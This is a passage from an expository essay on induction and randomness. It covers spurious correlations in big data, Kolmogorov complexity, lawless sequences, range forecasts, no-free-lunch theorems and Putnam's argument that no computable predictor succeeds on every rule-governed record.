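Researchers have used these theorems in a dispute about scientific method. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that with enough data, scientists could do without theories and rely on correlations found by computers. Calude and Longo (2017), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, replied that a large enough database contains regularities whatever it is about. They imagine a data miner who labels each month according to which statistics moved together, such as marriages and drownings. By van der Waerden's theorem, one label will recur at regular intervals as many times as the miner likes if there are enough months. This would happen even if someone chose the labels by throwing dice.

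They also consider the reply that the data may come from a deterministic system, where the past is bound to return. Henri Poincaré proved that in a wide class of deterministic systems, almost every state comes back as close as one likes to where it began, infinitely often. But the average time to return to a region is one divided by the region's probability. In a standard illustration, 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns. Every second a number is drawn at random, and the ball with that number moves to the other urn. The expected time until all the balls are back in the first urn is about 2<sup>100</sup> seconds, or three trillion times the age of the universe.

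Calude and Longo are right that finding a regularity in a big database is not, by itself, a reason to expect it to continue. But Ramsey's and van der Waerden's theorems explain few of the false patterns that researchers find, because the theorems need such large databases. Even if each month gets one of only two labels, a record of 22,528 months, or nearly 1,900 years, can avoid having 12 equal labels at regular intervals. Shorter databases are full of accidental patterns mainly because chance produces many more of them than the theorems guarantee and because computers can search a great many combinations. Other false correlations come from ordinary mistakes. One of Calude and Longo's own examples is a 2010 study by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked high public debt to slow growth and did not hold up when others repeated the analysis. The critics blamed a spreadsheet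 error and the choice and weighting of the data, not the size of the database.

The same mathematics can help separate real patterns from forced ones. In *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2019) propose counting a correlation as potentially meaningful only if it exceeds the minimum that must occur. They use a 1959 result by A. W. Goodman (not the Goodman of "grue"), which extends the party of six to larger groups. In a large group, at least about a quarter of all trios must be all acquaintances or all strangers. Pawliuk and Waddell applied this to 16 votes from 1984 by the 435 members of the United States House of Representatives, counting two members as similar if they differed on no more than a set number of votes. At least 3,382,488 of the 13,624,345 trios had to be all similar or all dissimilar. They concluded that the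 observed pattern was very unlikely to be random.

Exceeding the minimum is a weak test, however. If any two members were similar with probability 0.9, independently of every other pair, about 73% of trios would be uniform, nearly three times the minimum. Some excess also follows from the definition of similarity, since two members who each vote almost exactly like a third must vote fairly like each other. A scientist who wants to know whether a correlation will last still has to test it on data that were not used to find it, much as Peirce recommended for his poets.

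### Records without rules

A short argument shows that claim (b) fails for most infinite records.

Every rule is a finite text, so a list of all finite texts, ordered by length and then alphabetically, includes every rule. Many of these texts are nonsense or stop after finitely many entries. Removing them leaves rules that each produce one infinite record. We can then build a new record whose first entry is the opposite of the first record's first entry, whose second entry is the opposite of the second record's second entry, and so on. This new record differs from every record on the list in at least one place, so no rule produces it. Georg Cantor used this diagonal argument in the 1890s to show that some infinite collections are too big to list.

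The recipe for the new record resembles a rule but isn't one, because following it requires knowing which texts to cross out. If it were a rule, there would be a contradiction. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine in general whether a set of instructions will eventually stop, and no algorithm can do the crossing out either.

Records with rules are also so rare that a fair coin has probability zero of producing one. The chance that the coin matches the first 11 entries of the first record on the list is 1 in 2<sup>11</sup>, the chance that it matches the first 12 entries of the second is 1 in 2<sup>12</sup>, and so on down the list. These chances add up to at most 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, so the chance that the coin produces any record with a rule is no greater than that. Starting with 101 entries instead of 11 lowers the limit to 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, and starting with more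 can make it as small as one likes, so the probability must be zero. As Calude and Svozil point out in *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds*, zero probability does not mean impossibility, since the coin could still produce the alternating record, which has a rule.

They also report a stronger result. With probability one, no rule can give infinitely many entries of a coin-tossed record without error, even if it skips the rest. Any one rule has probability zero of doing this, and because the rules can be listed one by one, the probability that any of them succeeds is also zero.

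Leibniz's claim that a formula can be found through any set of points therefore does not extend to endless records. Some endless records look disorderly but do follow a rule. One, suggested by D. G. Champernowne's work of 1933, writes out every finite string in order of length, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, run together without gaps. Its rule takes one line to state, but according to Calude and Svozil, no observer inside such a world could establish in a finite time that a rule produced it, because some record without a rule begins in exactly the same way.

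### Measuring the length of a description

Every finite record has a rule, because the instruction "print the following" and a copy of the record always works. This trivial rule is no shorter than the record, and it gives no information about the next entry. A finite record is orderly if it has a short rule. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made this idea exact. For a fixed general-purpose programming language whose programs are written in 0s and 1s, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A million alternating entries have a very low complexity, since the program needs only the instruction to alternate and the number one million. Because of the trivial rule, no record's complexity can exceed its length by more than a small fixed amount, which covers the instruction to print.

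Most records are about as complex as they could be. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, records with 20 entries. To shorten one of them by more than 10 bits, a program must be at most 9 bits long. There is one program of length zero, at most two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 512 of length nine, which makes at most 1,023 in all. Each program prints at most one record, so at most 1,023 of the 1,048,576 records, or fewer than one in 1,024, can be shortened by more than 10 bits. By the same count, fewer than one in 1,024 records of any given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

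This is compatible with van der Waerden's theorem, which guarantees regularly spaced equal symbols in every long record. A pattern makes a record compressible only if stating it takes less space than it saves, and these unavoidable patterns do not meet that condition. In a record of 9,961,472 entries, the theorem may guarantee no more than 19 equal symbols at equal spacing. Knowing about such a run saves 18 bits, because the first symbol determines the others, but stating where the run starts and how far apart its symbols are takes about 41 bits. A run of 40, which that many coin tosses usually contain, saves about as many bits as it takes to state.

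Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single 0 means "print the collected works of Shakespeare", and the collected works would then have a complexity of one bit. But the difference between any two general-purpose languages is limited, because a programmer can write a translator from one into the other. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, the complexities of a record in the two languages differ by at most about 10,000 bits. This hardly matters for a record of a billion entries, but for a record of 1,000 entries it can matter more than anything in the record itself. Goodman's problem returns here, since a language with "grue" built in gives grue-like records short descriptions. The choice of language affects which records count as simple, but the counting argument holds in every language, so no language makes most records simple.

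### Whether most laws are spurious

Calude and Longo draw their strongest conclusion from this count. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and a database random if no program can shorten it much. Since nearly all large databases are random in this sense, they infer that nearly all correlations are spurious.

The inference wrongly treats every possible database as equally likely to occur. Calude and Longo themselves cite a test in which a good file-compression program reduced files to about 86.4% of their length on average. They calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits has a chance of less than 1 in 10<sup>82</sup> of shrinking that much. People's files shrink anyway because their contents aren't random. The counting argument shows that a database drawn at random from all possible databases would almost certainly lack useful order, but not how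 much order there is in the databases that scientists collect.

Calude and Svozil extend the argument to the universe as a whole. They suppose that the universe is a binary record whose inhabitants can examine at most about 10<sup>82</sup> entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If every record is equally likely, those entries are almost certain to form a random string, and any law the inhabitants confirm would then be spurious. Calude and Svozil suggest that the laws of science are local correlations rather than universal truths, but that spurious laws can still be useful and give insight.

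The premise that every record is equally likely is doubtful here too. Müller's theory, for example, gives more weight to records with short descriptions and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about whether regularities last. The argument also defines randomness loosely, because it allows a program to shorten a random string by a chosen fraction. If that fraction is one per cent, a string of 10<sup>82</sup> entries may still count as random although a program can shorten it by nearly 10<sup>80</sup> bits. Its first 10<sup>79</sup> entries could alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and anyone who bet on alternation during that stretch would be right for longer than any civilisation could last. The argument does establish the narrower point that no finite run of successes can prove a law universal, but Hume had already reached that conclusion without the mathematics.

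### Why nobody can certify disorder

Suppose a forecaster has searched for a short description of a long record, found none, and wants to know whether to stop. If a short description exists, the forecaster can eventually find it by running all programs side by side, giving each a little more time on every round, and noting whenever one prints the record. An algorithm can therefore produce an ever-growing list of correct upper limits on complexity, which Calude and Longo include among its basic properties. But the search will never show that no shorter description exists, because some short programs will still be running and may or may not print the record later.

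No cleverer method can get round this. If an algorithm could sometimes certify, always correctly, that a record has no description shorter than a million bits, someone could write a program that applies it to every record and prints the first one certified. The program would switch between records so that it doesn't get stuck on one for which the algorithm never finishes. It would consist of the certifying algorithm, the number one million and a few instructions, and might be 10,000 bits long. If the algorithm ever certified a record, the program would be a 10,000-bit description of a record that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can never certify that any record needs a million bits.

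The same reasoning applies to every certifying algorithm once the required length is well above the algorithm's own size. Yet by the counting argument, nearly all records of two million entries have no description shorter than a million bits. Almost every long record is disorderly in this sense, but above a certain required length, an algorithm cannot confirm this for any record. For claim (d), about what a reasoner can find, this means that a reasoner who fails to find a rule can rarely be sure there is none.

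### Laws as compressions

Chaitin's slogan "compression is comprehension" expresses a widespread view of what scientists do. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, compares the laws of physics to the formulas for π. The digits of π look disorderly and never end, but a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. Similarly, Newton's equations and a planet's position and velocity at one moment can replace a table of its positions over centuries. Zenil thinks such laws are valuable because they let astronomers calculate a planet's position before it gets there. Solomonoff designed a predictor that favours short descriptions.

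This view fits the best-system account of laws. It also replaces that account's vague notion of simplicity with a length in bits, though only after someone has chosen a language.

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister objected that real data can't be compressed in this way. Each measurement depends partly on small disturbances that follow no pattern, so in his view a list of measurements is incompressible as a whole, and a law picks out a pattern in the data without shortening them. This goes too far, because a pattern can shorten the list even when the noise can't be compressed. Suppose astronomers record a planet's position to ten digits, and the theory correctly gives the first seven while disturbances affect the last three. They can store the theory and the last three digits of each measurement, which takes about a third of the space.

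McAllister was right, however, that finding a law and shortening a record are different things. A record of fair coin tosses obeys an exact probabilistic law, but the law does not shorten the record, because it makes all sequences of tosses equally likely. A good code can shorten Eagle's record of double sixes to roughly 18% of its length because the 1s are so rare, but shortening it does not help anyone predict them.

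## Proofs about stable frequencies

The popular argument uses the fair coin to support claim (c), that every record has a statistical description. Mathematicians have proved that fair-coin records settle into steady proportions, but also that many other records never do.

### The law of large numbers

The law of large numbers is the theorem that, with probability one, the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses tends to one half. This means that the share eventually stays within any margin we choose around one half, however small.

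The theorem holds because large imbalances quickly become improbable. After *n* tosses, the chance that the share of heads lies outside the range from 40% to 60% is at most 2e<sup>−*n*/50</sup>, which for 1,000 tosses is about four in a billion. This bound shrinks so fast that its values for 1,000 tosses, 1,001 tosses and so on without end add up to less than one in four million, so the share will almost certainly stay within the range from toss 1,000 onwards. If we start the sum later, the total becomes as small as we like, so the chance that the share keeps leaving the range for ever is zero. The same reasoning works for narrower ranges, though they need more tosses.

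In this sense a fair-coin record is orderly, even though its next entry remains a guess.

However, the theorem assumes independent tosses with a fixed chance of heads. It derives stable frequencies from a stable probability, so it can't show that every record has one or the other. It also allows the coin to land heads for ever, though with probability zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that this is awkward for anyone who defines probability as long-run frequency. The frequency converges only with probability one, so the definition is circular.

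Von Mises, who defined probability by frequency, avoided circularity by making the stable frequency an axiom. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, explain that he regarded the existence of suitable sequences as a fact of experience, since thousands of people had invented systems for beating the casino and all had failed in the long run. The statistician Philip Dawid was more cautious in *On Individual Risk* (2014). He wrote that even the existence of a limit must remain an assumption because nobody can observe infinitely many tosses, though the behaviour of real frequencies in repeated trials gives it some support. This is good evidence about coins and similar devices, but it does not extend to every possible record.

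### Lawful sequences

In *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness*, Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998) tried to define a random sequence as one that follows no law at all, so they needed a very broad definition of a law. They called an infinite sequence *lawful* if some algorithm, given any beginning of the sequence, produces a finite list of possible continuations that includes the actual one and leaves out at least one other. A sequence is *lawless* if no algorithm can do this.

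The continuations can be any length. In the earlier example, the record never has two 0s in a row. After a 1, either symbol can come next, but the next two entries cannot both be 0s. An algorithm can therefore list 01, 10 and 11 as the possible next two entries, so the record is lawful.

The attempt to define randomness as lawlessness failed, because every sequence that obeys the law of large numbers is lawful. If the share of 1s tends to one half, it stays above 40% after some stage *N*. Given a beginning of *m* entries, where *m* is at least *N*, an algorithm can list every continuation up to a total length of 3*m* in which at least 40% of all the entries are 1s. The actual continuation must be on this list. The list leaves out the continuation in which all the new entries are 0s, because at most *m* of the 3*m* entries, or one third, would then be 1s. For beginnings shorter than *N*, the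 algorithm contains a copy of the first *N* entries and reads off the next one.

Suppose 100 tosses have produced 50 heads. By this rule, the first 300 tosses will include at least 120 heads, so the next 200 must include at least 70. A fair coin would produce fewer than 70 heads in 200 tosses only about once in 140,000 attempts, so the rule excludes very little. It also gives no information about any single toss.

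The rule holds only from stage *N* onwards, and no finite number of tosses is enough to locate that stage. Someone who knows that the coin is fair can choose *N* = 1,000 and will almost certainly be right. But if the record's origin is unknown, its share of 1s might stay near one half for a billion entries and then sink to 10%. The proof shows that a correct algorithm exists but doesn't identify it. This is enough to make a sequence lawful, but it doesn't establish claim (d), that a reasoner can find and use the pattern.

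The argument also works when the share of 1s never converges, as long as it eventually stays above some fixed level greater than zero or below some fixed level less than 100%. The proof then uses a longer list of continuations in place of the one of length 3*m*.

### Records whose frequencies never settle

The earlier record of doubling blocks, this time starting with a 1 (1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on), has no long-run frequency. After each block of 0s, exactly one third of the entries so far are 1s. After each block of 1s, the share is a little over two thirds: 5 out of 7, then 21 out of 31, then 85 out of 127. The share keeps swinging between these levels however much data we collect, because each block is twice as long as the previous one.

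The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a notion of frequency that would apply to every infinite record. He observed that the running share of 1s always has at least one accumulation point, a value it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. This is correct, but *Problems with Popper* (2012) objects that there may be many such values. In the record of doubling blocks, every number between one third and two thirds is an accumulation point, so Popper's observation does not pick out a single probability.

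A forecaster who knows the rule for this record doesn't need a frequency, since the rule gives every entry. A fair-coin record has a frequency but no rule, and a lawless record has neither.

In a lawless record, the share of 1s comes arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100% infinitely often. De Cooman and De Bock proved this in *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) by adapting the argument about coin tosses. Suppose that the share of 1s stayed below 90% from some stage on. Given the first *m* entries, an algorithm could then list every continuation to length 10*m* with a share below 90%. The list would omit the continuation in which the next 9*m* entries are all 1s, so the record would be lawful. A lawless record must therefore reach 90% infinitely often. The same argument works for any level below 100%, and swapping the symbols shows that the share also falls below 10%, 1% and so on.

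These swings have to be very long. If 10% of the first million entries are 1s, the share doesn't reach 90% until entry nine million, even if every entry after the first million is a 1.

To show that lawless records exist, we can imagine building one. We list all algorithms, choose any beginning for the record, and take the algorithms in turn. If an algorithm, given the current beginning, outputs a list of possible continuations that leaves some out, we add one that it left out. If it outputs no such list, it has already failed, and we move to the next. No algorithm correctly limits the resulting record. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because no algorithm can always determine whether another will ever produce an output.

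Probabilities that change from entry to entry cannot describe such a record either, at least if an algorithm can compute them. The next *j* entries can go in 2<sup>*j*</sup> ways, so under any probability law at least one of these ways has a chance of at most 1 in 2<sup>*j*</sup>. For every possible beginning, an algorithm can therefore pick one continuation so improbable that the chances of all the picked continuations add up to less than one in a million. A record that never followed any of these picks would be lawful, because an algorithm could rule out one continuation at each stage. A lawless record must therefore follow a pick at some point, which had less than a one in a million chance of happening under that law. The same argument works for one in a billion or one in a trillion, so a lawless record fails the tests for every computable probability law.

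Claim (c) is trivially true of every record if writing out an infinite record counts as describing it, but not otherwise. Muchnik and his co-authors remark that mathematicians count a sequence as random for any probability law that gives it a chance greater than zero. The record of all 0s, for example, is random for a coin that always lands tails. In the same way, any record is random for a law that gives it probability one. But stating such a law for a lawless record means writing out the whole record, which is infinite and has no rule.

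### Two senses of "almost all"

A defender of the popular argument might reply that lawless records are rare exceptions. Whether they are depends on how we measure the size of an infinite set of records. Counting doesn't help, because there are exactly as many lawful records as lawless ones.

The first method uses probability. In this sense, a property holds for almost all records if flipping a fair coin produces a record with that property with probability one. By the law of large numbers, almost all records have a stable share of 1s, so almost all are lawful.

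The second method uses topology, the part of mathematics that deals with closeness. Two records are close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. A set of records is *nowhere dense* if we can extend any finite beginning to one that no record in the set has. One example is the set of records in which the share of 1s stays below 60% from entry 1,000 onwards, because we can add 1s to any beginning until it has more than 1,000 entries and more than 60% of them are 1s. A set is *meagre*, or of the first category, if it is a union of nowhere dense sets that we can list one after another. A property holds for almost all records in the sense of category if the exceptions form a meagre set.

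Every record that obeys the law of large numbers belongs to a set like the one in the example, possibly with a different number in place of 1,000. The set of all such records is therefore meagre. Muchnik and colleagues proved that the set of all lawful sequences is also meagre, so in this sense almost all sequences are lawless.

The two methods agree on some questions and give opposite answers to others:

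| Records that | By fair-coin probability | By category |
|---|---|---|
| have a rule that produces them | almost none | almost none |
| contain every finite string of 0s and 1s | almost all | almost all |
| obey the law of large numbers | almost all | almost none |
| are lawful | almost all | almost none |

A game shows how probability and category differ. Two players build a record together, taking turns to add as many entries as they like. If a coin chose the entries, the record would almost certainly be lawful. But the second player can always make the record lawless, whatever the first player does, by dealing with one more algorithm on each turn, and category measures what a player can force in this way.

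*Is the Universe Lawful?* (Calude and Meyerstein, 1999) draws on a theorem of Calude and Tudor Zamfirescu that goes further. For most numbers in the sense of Baire category, written in any base, the share of digits that belong to any given string keeps swinging between values close to 0 and close to 1 as more digits are counted. Calude and Zamfirescu concluded that most numbers obey no probability laws.

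This conclusion depends on the choice of category, just as the opposite conclusion depends on the choice of coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, almost all records have 70% heads, and the records with an even split have probability zero. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011) note in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* that a coin's bias can be recovered from any single sequence that is random for that coin. A record therefore cannot be random for two coins with different biases.

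Some probability laws do not give stable frequencies. Suppose one coin has a 90% chance of heads and another has a 10% chance. Someone tosses the first coin once, the second twice, the first four times, the second eight times and so on. With probability one, the share of heads will swing between about 37% and 63% for ever, so heads will have no long-run frequency.

Anyone who argues that almost all records have stable frequencies has therefore already assumed a chance law that produces the records. Landsman (2023) argues in *Typical = random* that even treating all strings of a given length as equally likely, which may seem to assume nothing, is an important assumption. Category also depends on a choice about which records count as close. Calude, Meyerstein and Salomaa (2011) mention in *The Universe is lawless* that the law of large numbers holds for most sequences again if we slightly modify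 the usual topology.

Neither method shows what kind of record our universe is. But claim (c) is about every record, so a single lawless one refutes it.

### Forecasts that give a range

De Cooman and De Bock investigated whether something statistical must still be true of any record, perhaps something less definite than a single probability. They allowed a forecast to be a range, such as "the probability of a 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6".

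To use such forecasts, we need to know when a record fits one. Matching the overall frequency is not enough, since half the entries of the alternating record are 1s but it doesn't look like coin tossing. Von Mises therefore added a second axiom, which requires the share of 1s among entries picked by any suitable selection rule to be the same as in the whole record. Such a rule must determine whether to pick each entry before its value is revealed. The alternating record fails this test, because selecting every second entry gives only 1s.

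In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville showed that even this was too weak. For any list of selection rules, he could construct a record that passes all of them but has at least as many 0s as 1s at every point. A gambler could exploit that bias without going into debt. Ville therefore replaced selection with betting. In the modern version of his idea, a gambler starts with a fixed sum, never borrows and bets on each entry at the forecast odds. A record is random for the forecast if no computable betting strategy makes the gambler's wealth grow without limit.

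De Cooman and De Bock extended this to ranges by giving the forecaster two prices. If a ticket pays one euro when the next entry is a 1 and nothing otherwise, a forecaster who gives the range 0.4 to 0.6 will buy it for 40 cents or less and sell it for 60 cents or more. A wider range makes it harder to win money from the forecaster, so more records count as random for that range.

Suppose the chance of a 1 is 0.7 on odd-numbered entries and 0.3 on even-numbered ones. In the long run half the entries are 1s, but the constant forecast of 0.5 does not fit. Before every odd entry, a gambler can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the entry is 1, and make an average profit of 20 cents on each. Among constant forecasts, only ranges that include everything from 0.3 to 0.7 fit. A forecaster who doesn't know that the chance alternates can still make a correct forecast, but a less precise one.

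In this example, the range only makes up for ignorance of a simple pattern, but De Cooman and De Bock proved that this is not always so. For any range, there are records that are random for it but not for any computable forecast that is consistently narrower by some fixed amount, even if that forecast changes with every entry. They constructed these records from precise probabilities that no algorithm can compute and that infinitely often differ substantially from each narrower computable forecast. A being with unlimited powers could know these probabilities, but a reasoner limited to algorithms would have to use the range. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) gives a related interpretation, in which a range forecast stands for a set of precise probability laws.

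The widest possible range is "between 0 and 1". A forecaster who gives it buys tickets only if they are free and sells them only for a full euro, so no gambler can profit. Every record is therefore random for this forecast. Similarly, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts range forecasts as calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. "Between 0 and 1" always passes this test because it excludes nothing.

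Only this empty forecast fits a lawless record, if the forecast has to stay the same throughout. Any narrower range would limit the long-run share of 1s, and a lawless record breaks every such limit. The empty forecast is also the only constant one that fits the alternating record, but there the reason is that a gambler who knows the rule would win every bet against a narrower range. Someone who knows the rule can also replace the constant forecast with an exact forecast of every entry, which is impossible for a lawless record.

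For any constant forecast range narrower than 0 to 1, the records that are random for it form a meagre set. The full range from 0 to 1, which excludes nothing, is therefore the only constant forecast that fits most records in the sense of category. De Cooman and De Bock concluded that the important division is between this forecast and all those that exclude something, rather than between precise forecasts and ranges.

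### Finite records without a simple statistical model

Nobody has observed an infinite record. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) recounts that Kolmogorov thought infinite sequences had no place in discussions of how probability applies to the real world, because they do not exist there. In a finite record, the share of 1s is a definite number, so there is no question of whether it settles down. The remaining question is whether a simple statistical model fits the record.

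Kolmogorov made this exact using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a record. A model is a finite collection of records, such as all records of a million entries that contain exactly 300,000 1s. A model fits a record if the record is a typical member of the collection, meaning that, given the collection, no description of the record is much shorter than its position in a list of the members. In a collection with 2<sup>*k*</sup> members, the position takes *k* bits. A record of fair coin flips almost always fits the simplest model, the collection of all records of the same length.

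Kolmogorov called a record stochastic if a simple model fits it. In 1983 Alexander Shen proved that some records are not stochastic. His argument resembles the counting arguments about short descriptions. For records of a million entries, we can call a model simple if a program of at most 400,000 bits can print it. There are fewer than 2<sup>400,001</sup> such programs, so the simple models with at most 2<sup>599,998</sup> members contain fewer than 2<sup>999,999</sup> records in total. That is less than half of all records of this length, so some records belong to none of these models. The proof uses the first of them in alphabetical order.

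A program not much longer than 400,000 bits can print this record. It needs only the number of programs of up to 400,000 bits that eventually print a model, which takes about 400,000 bits to write down. It can run all of those programs side by side until that many have printed a model, then print the first record that the smaller models miss.

Any simple model that contains the record must therefore have more than 2<sup>599,998</sup> members. A typical member of such a model takes about 600,000 bits to specify, but this record takes only a little over 400,000. Fewer than one member in 2<sup>199,000</sup> can be specified in so few bits, so no simple model fits the record. The models that do fit have descriptions about as long as the record's shortest description.

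Such a record has considerable order, since a program can shorten it by more than half. But its order cannot be divided into a simple law and leftover chance, as the order in a planet's measured positions can. Claim (c) therefore also fails for some finite records, if a statistical description must be much simpler than the record it describes. A fair coin would practically never produce such a record, which may be why scientists do not expect to come across one.

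### The lawless-universe hypothesis

Calude and several colleagues have applied ideas about random sequences to the universe. Calude and Meyerstein supposed that the universe, especially the part beyond the solar system, is a very long sequence of bits, which instruments produce as they measure radiation from the sky. A typical infinite sequence contains every finite string somewhere, including the complete works of Shakespeare in any code. They concluded that tossing a fair coin would be enough to produce everything there is. We might be living on a long orderly stretch of the sequence, where scientists can find many laws of nature, but the order could end at any moment without warning.

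Calude, Meyerstein and Salomaa later called this the lawlessness hypothesis. They held that no law applies to the whole universe, but that local rules can hold over very large finite stretches, so the hypothesis is compatible with accurate eclipse predictions. They considered local order a consequence of randomness, because every random sequence contains every finite string infinitely often. A random sequence could, for example, begin with the first billion binary digits of π. They compared the idea to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a divine craftsman brings order to only part of an originally chaotic world. They doubted that anyone could formally prove the hypothesis and wanted people to judge it on practical grounds.

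These writers call random sequences lawless because no rule produces them. In the technical sense used by Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky, a fair-coin sequence is lawful because it obeys the law of large numbers. Calude and Meyerstein overlooked this difference when they wrote that a sequence containing every string lacks all order, even the law of large numbers. With probability one, a fair-coin sequence contains every string and also obeys that law. The sequence that lists all finite strings in turn also contains every string, and a rule produces it.

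A more serious difficulty follows from their own coin-tossing model. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the length of an orderly stretch doesn't affect what comes next. The chance that the next 40 bits all continue the order is 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. A telescope that follows a planet for one night records many more than 40 predictable bits. Suppose someone initially thought the hypothesis a billion times more likely than a universe with lasting laws. After 40 more bits that the lasting laws predicted exactly, they should think it about a thousand times less likely than such a universe.

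A defender could explain past order by saying that observers can exist only in orderly stretches, but this doesn't explain why the order continues. Among the stretches of a coin-toss sequence orderly enough to have produced us by now, only about one in a trillion stays orderly for another 40 bits.

The calculation does not rule out a universe that follows our laws exactly until some future date and then stops following them, so Hume's problem remains.

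The calculation also does not apply to a universe whose record is lawless in the technical sense, because such a record has no odds to calculate with. A lawless record also has orderly stretches of a kind that coin tosses almost never produce. At infinitely many points, a single symbol repeats for ten times as long as the whole record up to then. If there were only finitely many such stretches, an algorithm could rule out any more of them, and the record would be lawful. Someone living in one of these stretches could have made successful predictions for almost all of the universe's history so far, but could not estimate when the stretch would end.

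## Proofs that no predictor works in every world

Claim (d), that some reasoner can find and use a universe's patterns, fails for lawless records because they contain so little to find. It might still hold wherever there is a pattern. For any single record, some possible predictor happens to guess every entry correctly, so the claim is interesting only if one method must work across many universes. Several proofs show that no single method can do well in every universe, or even in every universe with a rule.

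### Every predictor gets the same scores

A predictor here is any fixed method that looks at the entries so far and guesses whether the next one will be 0 or 1. There are 1,048,576 possible records with 20 entries. Any predictor tested on all of them will guess at least 15 entries correctly on exactly 21,700 records, or about 2%. The number is the same for a predictor that always guesses 0 and for a sophisticated statistical method.

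We can see why by marking each guess with a tick or a cross. Anyone who has the predictor and its row of 20 marks can work out the record. The predictor's first guess is fixed, so the first mark reveals the first entry. That entry determines the second guess, so the second mark reveals the second entry, and so on. Different records therefore produce different rows of marks, and since there are as many possible rows as records, each row occurs exactly once. The number of records with at least 15 correct guesses therefore equals the number of rows with at least 15 ticks. There are 15,504 rows with 15 ticks, 4,845 with 16, 1,140 with 17, 190 with 18, 20 with 19 and one with 20, for a total of 21,700.

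*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the same point with someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings can go in eight ways, and there are 128 possible predictors. Each predictor is right every morning in one of the eight cases, wrong once in three cases, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every morning in the last. Predictors that give probabilities instead of guesses also have an average error of one half, though cautious ones have fewer very good and very bad results.

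Computer scientists call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the best-known ones in the 1990s, for programs that learn to classify things from examples. Suppose there are eight kinds of oatmeal, which differ in temperature, colour and smell, and a program has learned whether each of six kinds is tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever the program predicts, it is right about both kinds in one of these, about only one kind in two of them, and about neither in the last. Wolpert inferred that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Statisticians often choose the method that does best on data they have held back, but on Wolpert's view choosing the one that does worst would be equally justified.

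### Whether all records should count equally

The counting proof gives every record the same weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each entry. Critics of Wolpert replied in 1995 that this describes a random universe in which nobody can learn anything. The entries so far carry no information about the next one, so every way of using them works equally well. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz pointed out that under this weighting an endless record has, with probability one, an even split of 0s and 1s and no rule that produces it. People who adopt equal weights are therefore certain from the start that the world is irregular, even if they think they are being neutral.

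Wolpert answered that anyone who trusts a particular algorithm has to show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who needs a reason for equal weights, or for assigning weights to possible worlds at all. They keep a more modest conclusion that needs no weights, which is that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has a built-in bias towards some continuations and against others. They add that many standard methods require the user to state these assumptions openly as a model, and that a method can then be justified relative to the model. This is a good answer to Wolpert, but it also implies that the patterns in the data are never enough by themselves for a prediction.

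In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proved stronger results without using weights. Suppose a predictor succeeds on a record if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. From that point the record consists of the predictor's own guesses, so each finite beginning leads to only one such record. Finite beginnings can be listed, so the records on which the predictor succeeds can be listed too, and most records are missing from that list. If we also allow endless mistakes, provided that their share shrinks to zero, the predictor succeeds on too many records to list, but those records still form a meagre set.

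Any predictor can also be improved. If a predictor T fails on some record, a new predictor can follow T until it makes a mistake, then guess according to that record until it makes another, then return to T, and so on. The new predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every record where T does, and also on the record where T fails. So no predictor is the best. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had drawn this conclusion in 1963, when he wrote that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

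### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some record that has a rule. Without it, a defender of claim (d) could reasonably say that it is no fault in a predictor to fail on most of the records in these theorems, because they have no rule.

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any given evidence supports a prediction. Putnam thought such a formula should meet two conditions. An algorithm should be able to calculate it, and if a record has a rule, the formula should eventually give the correct next entry a probability above one half and keep doing so. He proved that no formula can do both. In a simplified version, the proof goes like this:

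1. Take any predictor that an algorithm can carry out, and ask it for the probability that the first entry is a 1.
2. If the answer is less than one half, write a 1. Otherwise, write a 0.
3. Show the predictor what you wrote, ask for the probability that the next entry is a 1, and apply step 2 again.
4. Carry on in this way for ever.

The predictor never gives the actual entry a probability above one half, so it never does better than a coin toss. Yet the record follows a rule, because running the predictor and applying step 2 produces every entry. The argument resembles Cantor's, but here the recipe is a rule because the predictor always gives an answer.

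Laplace's *rule of succession* is a simple example. If *k* of the first *n* entries are 1s, the rule gives the next entry a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being a 1. Hutter (2006) explains in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the formula follows from treating the entries as tosses of a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since the creation, and used the rule to calculate a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day.

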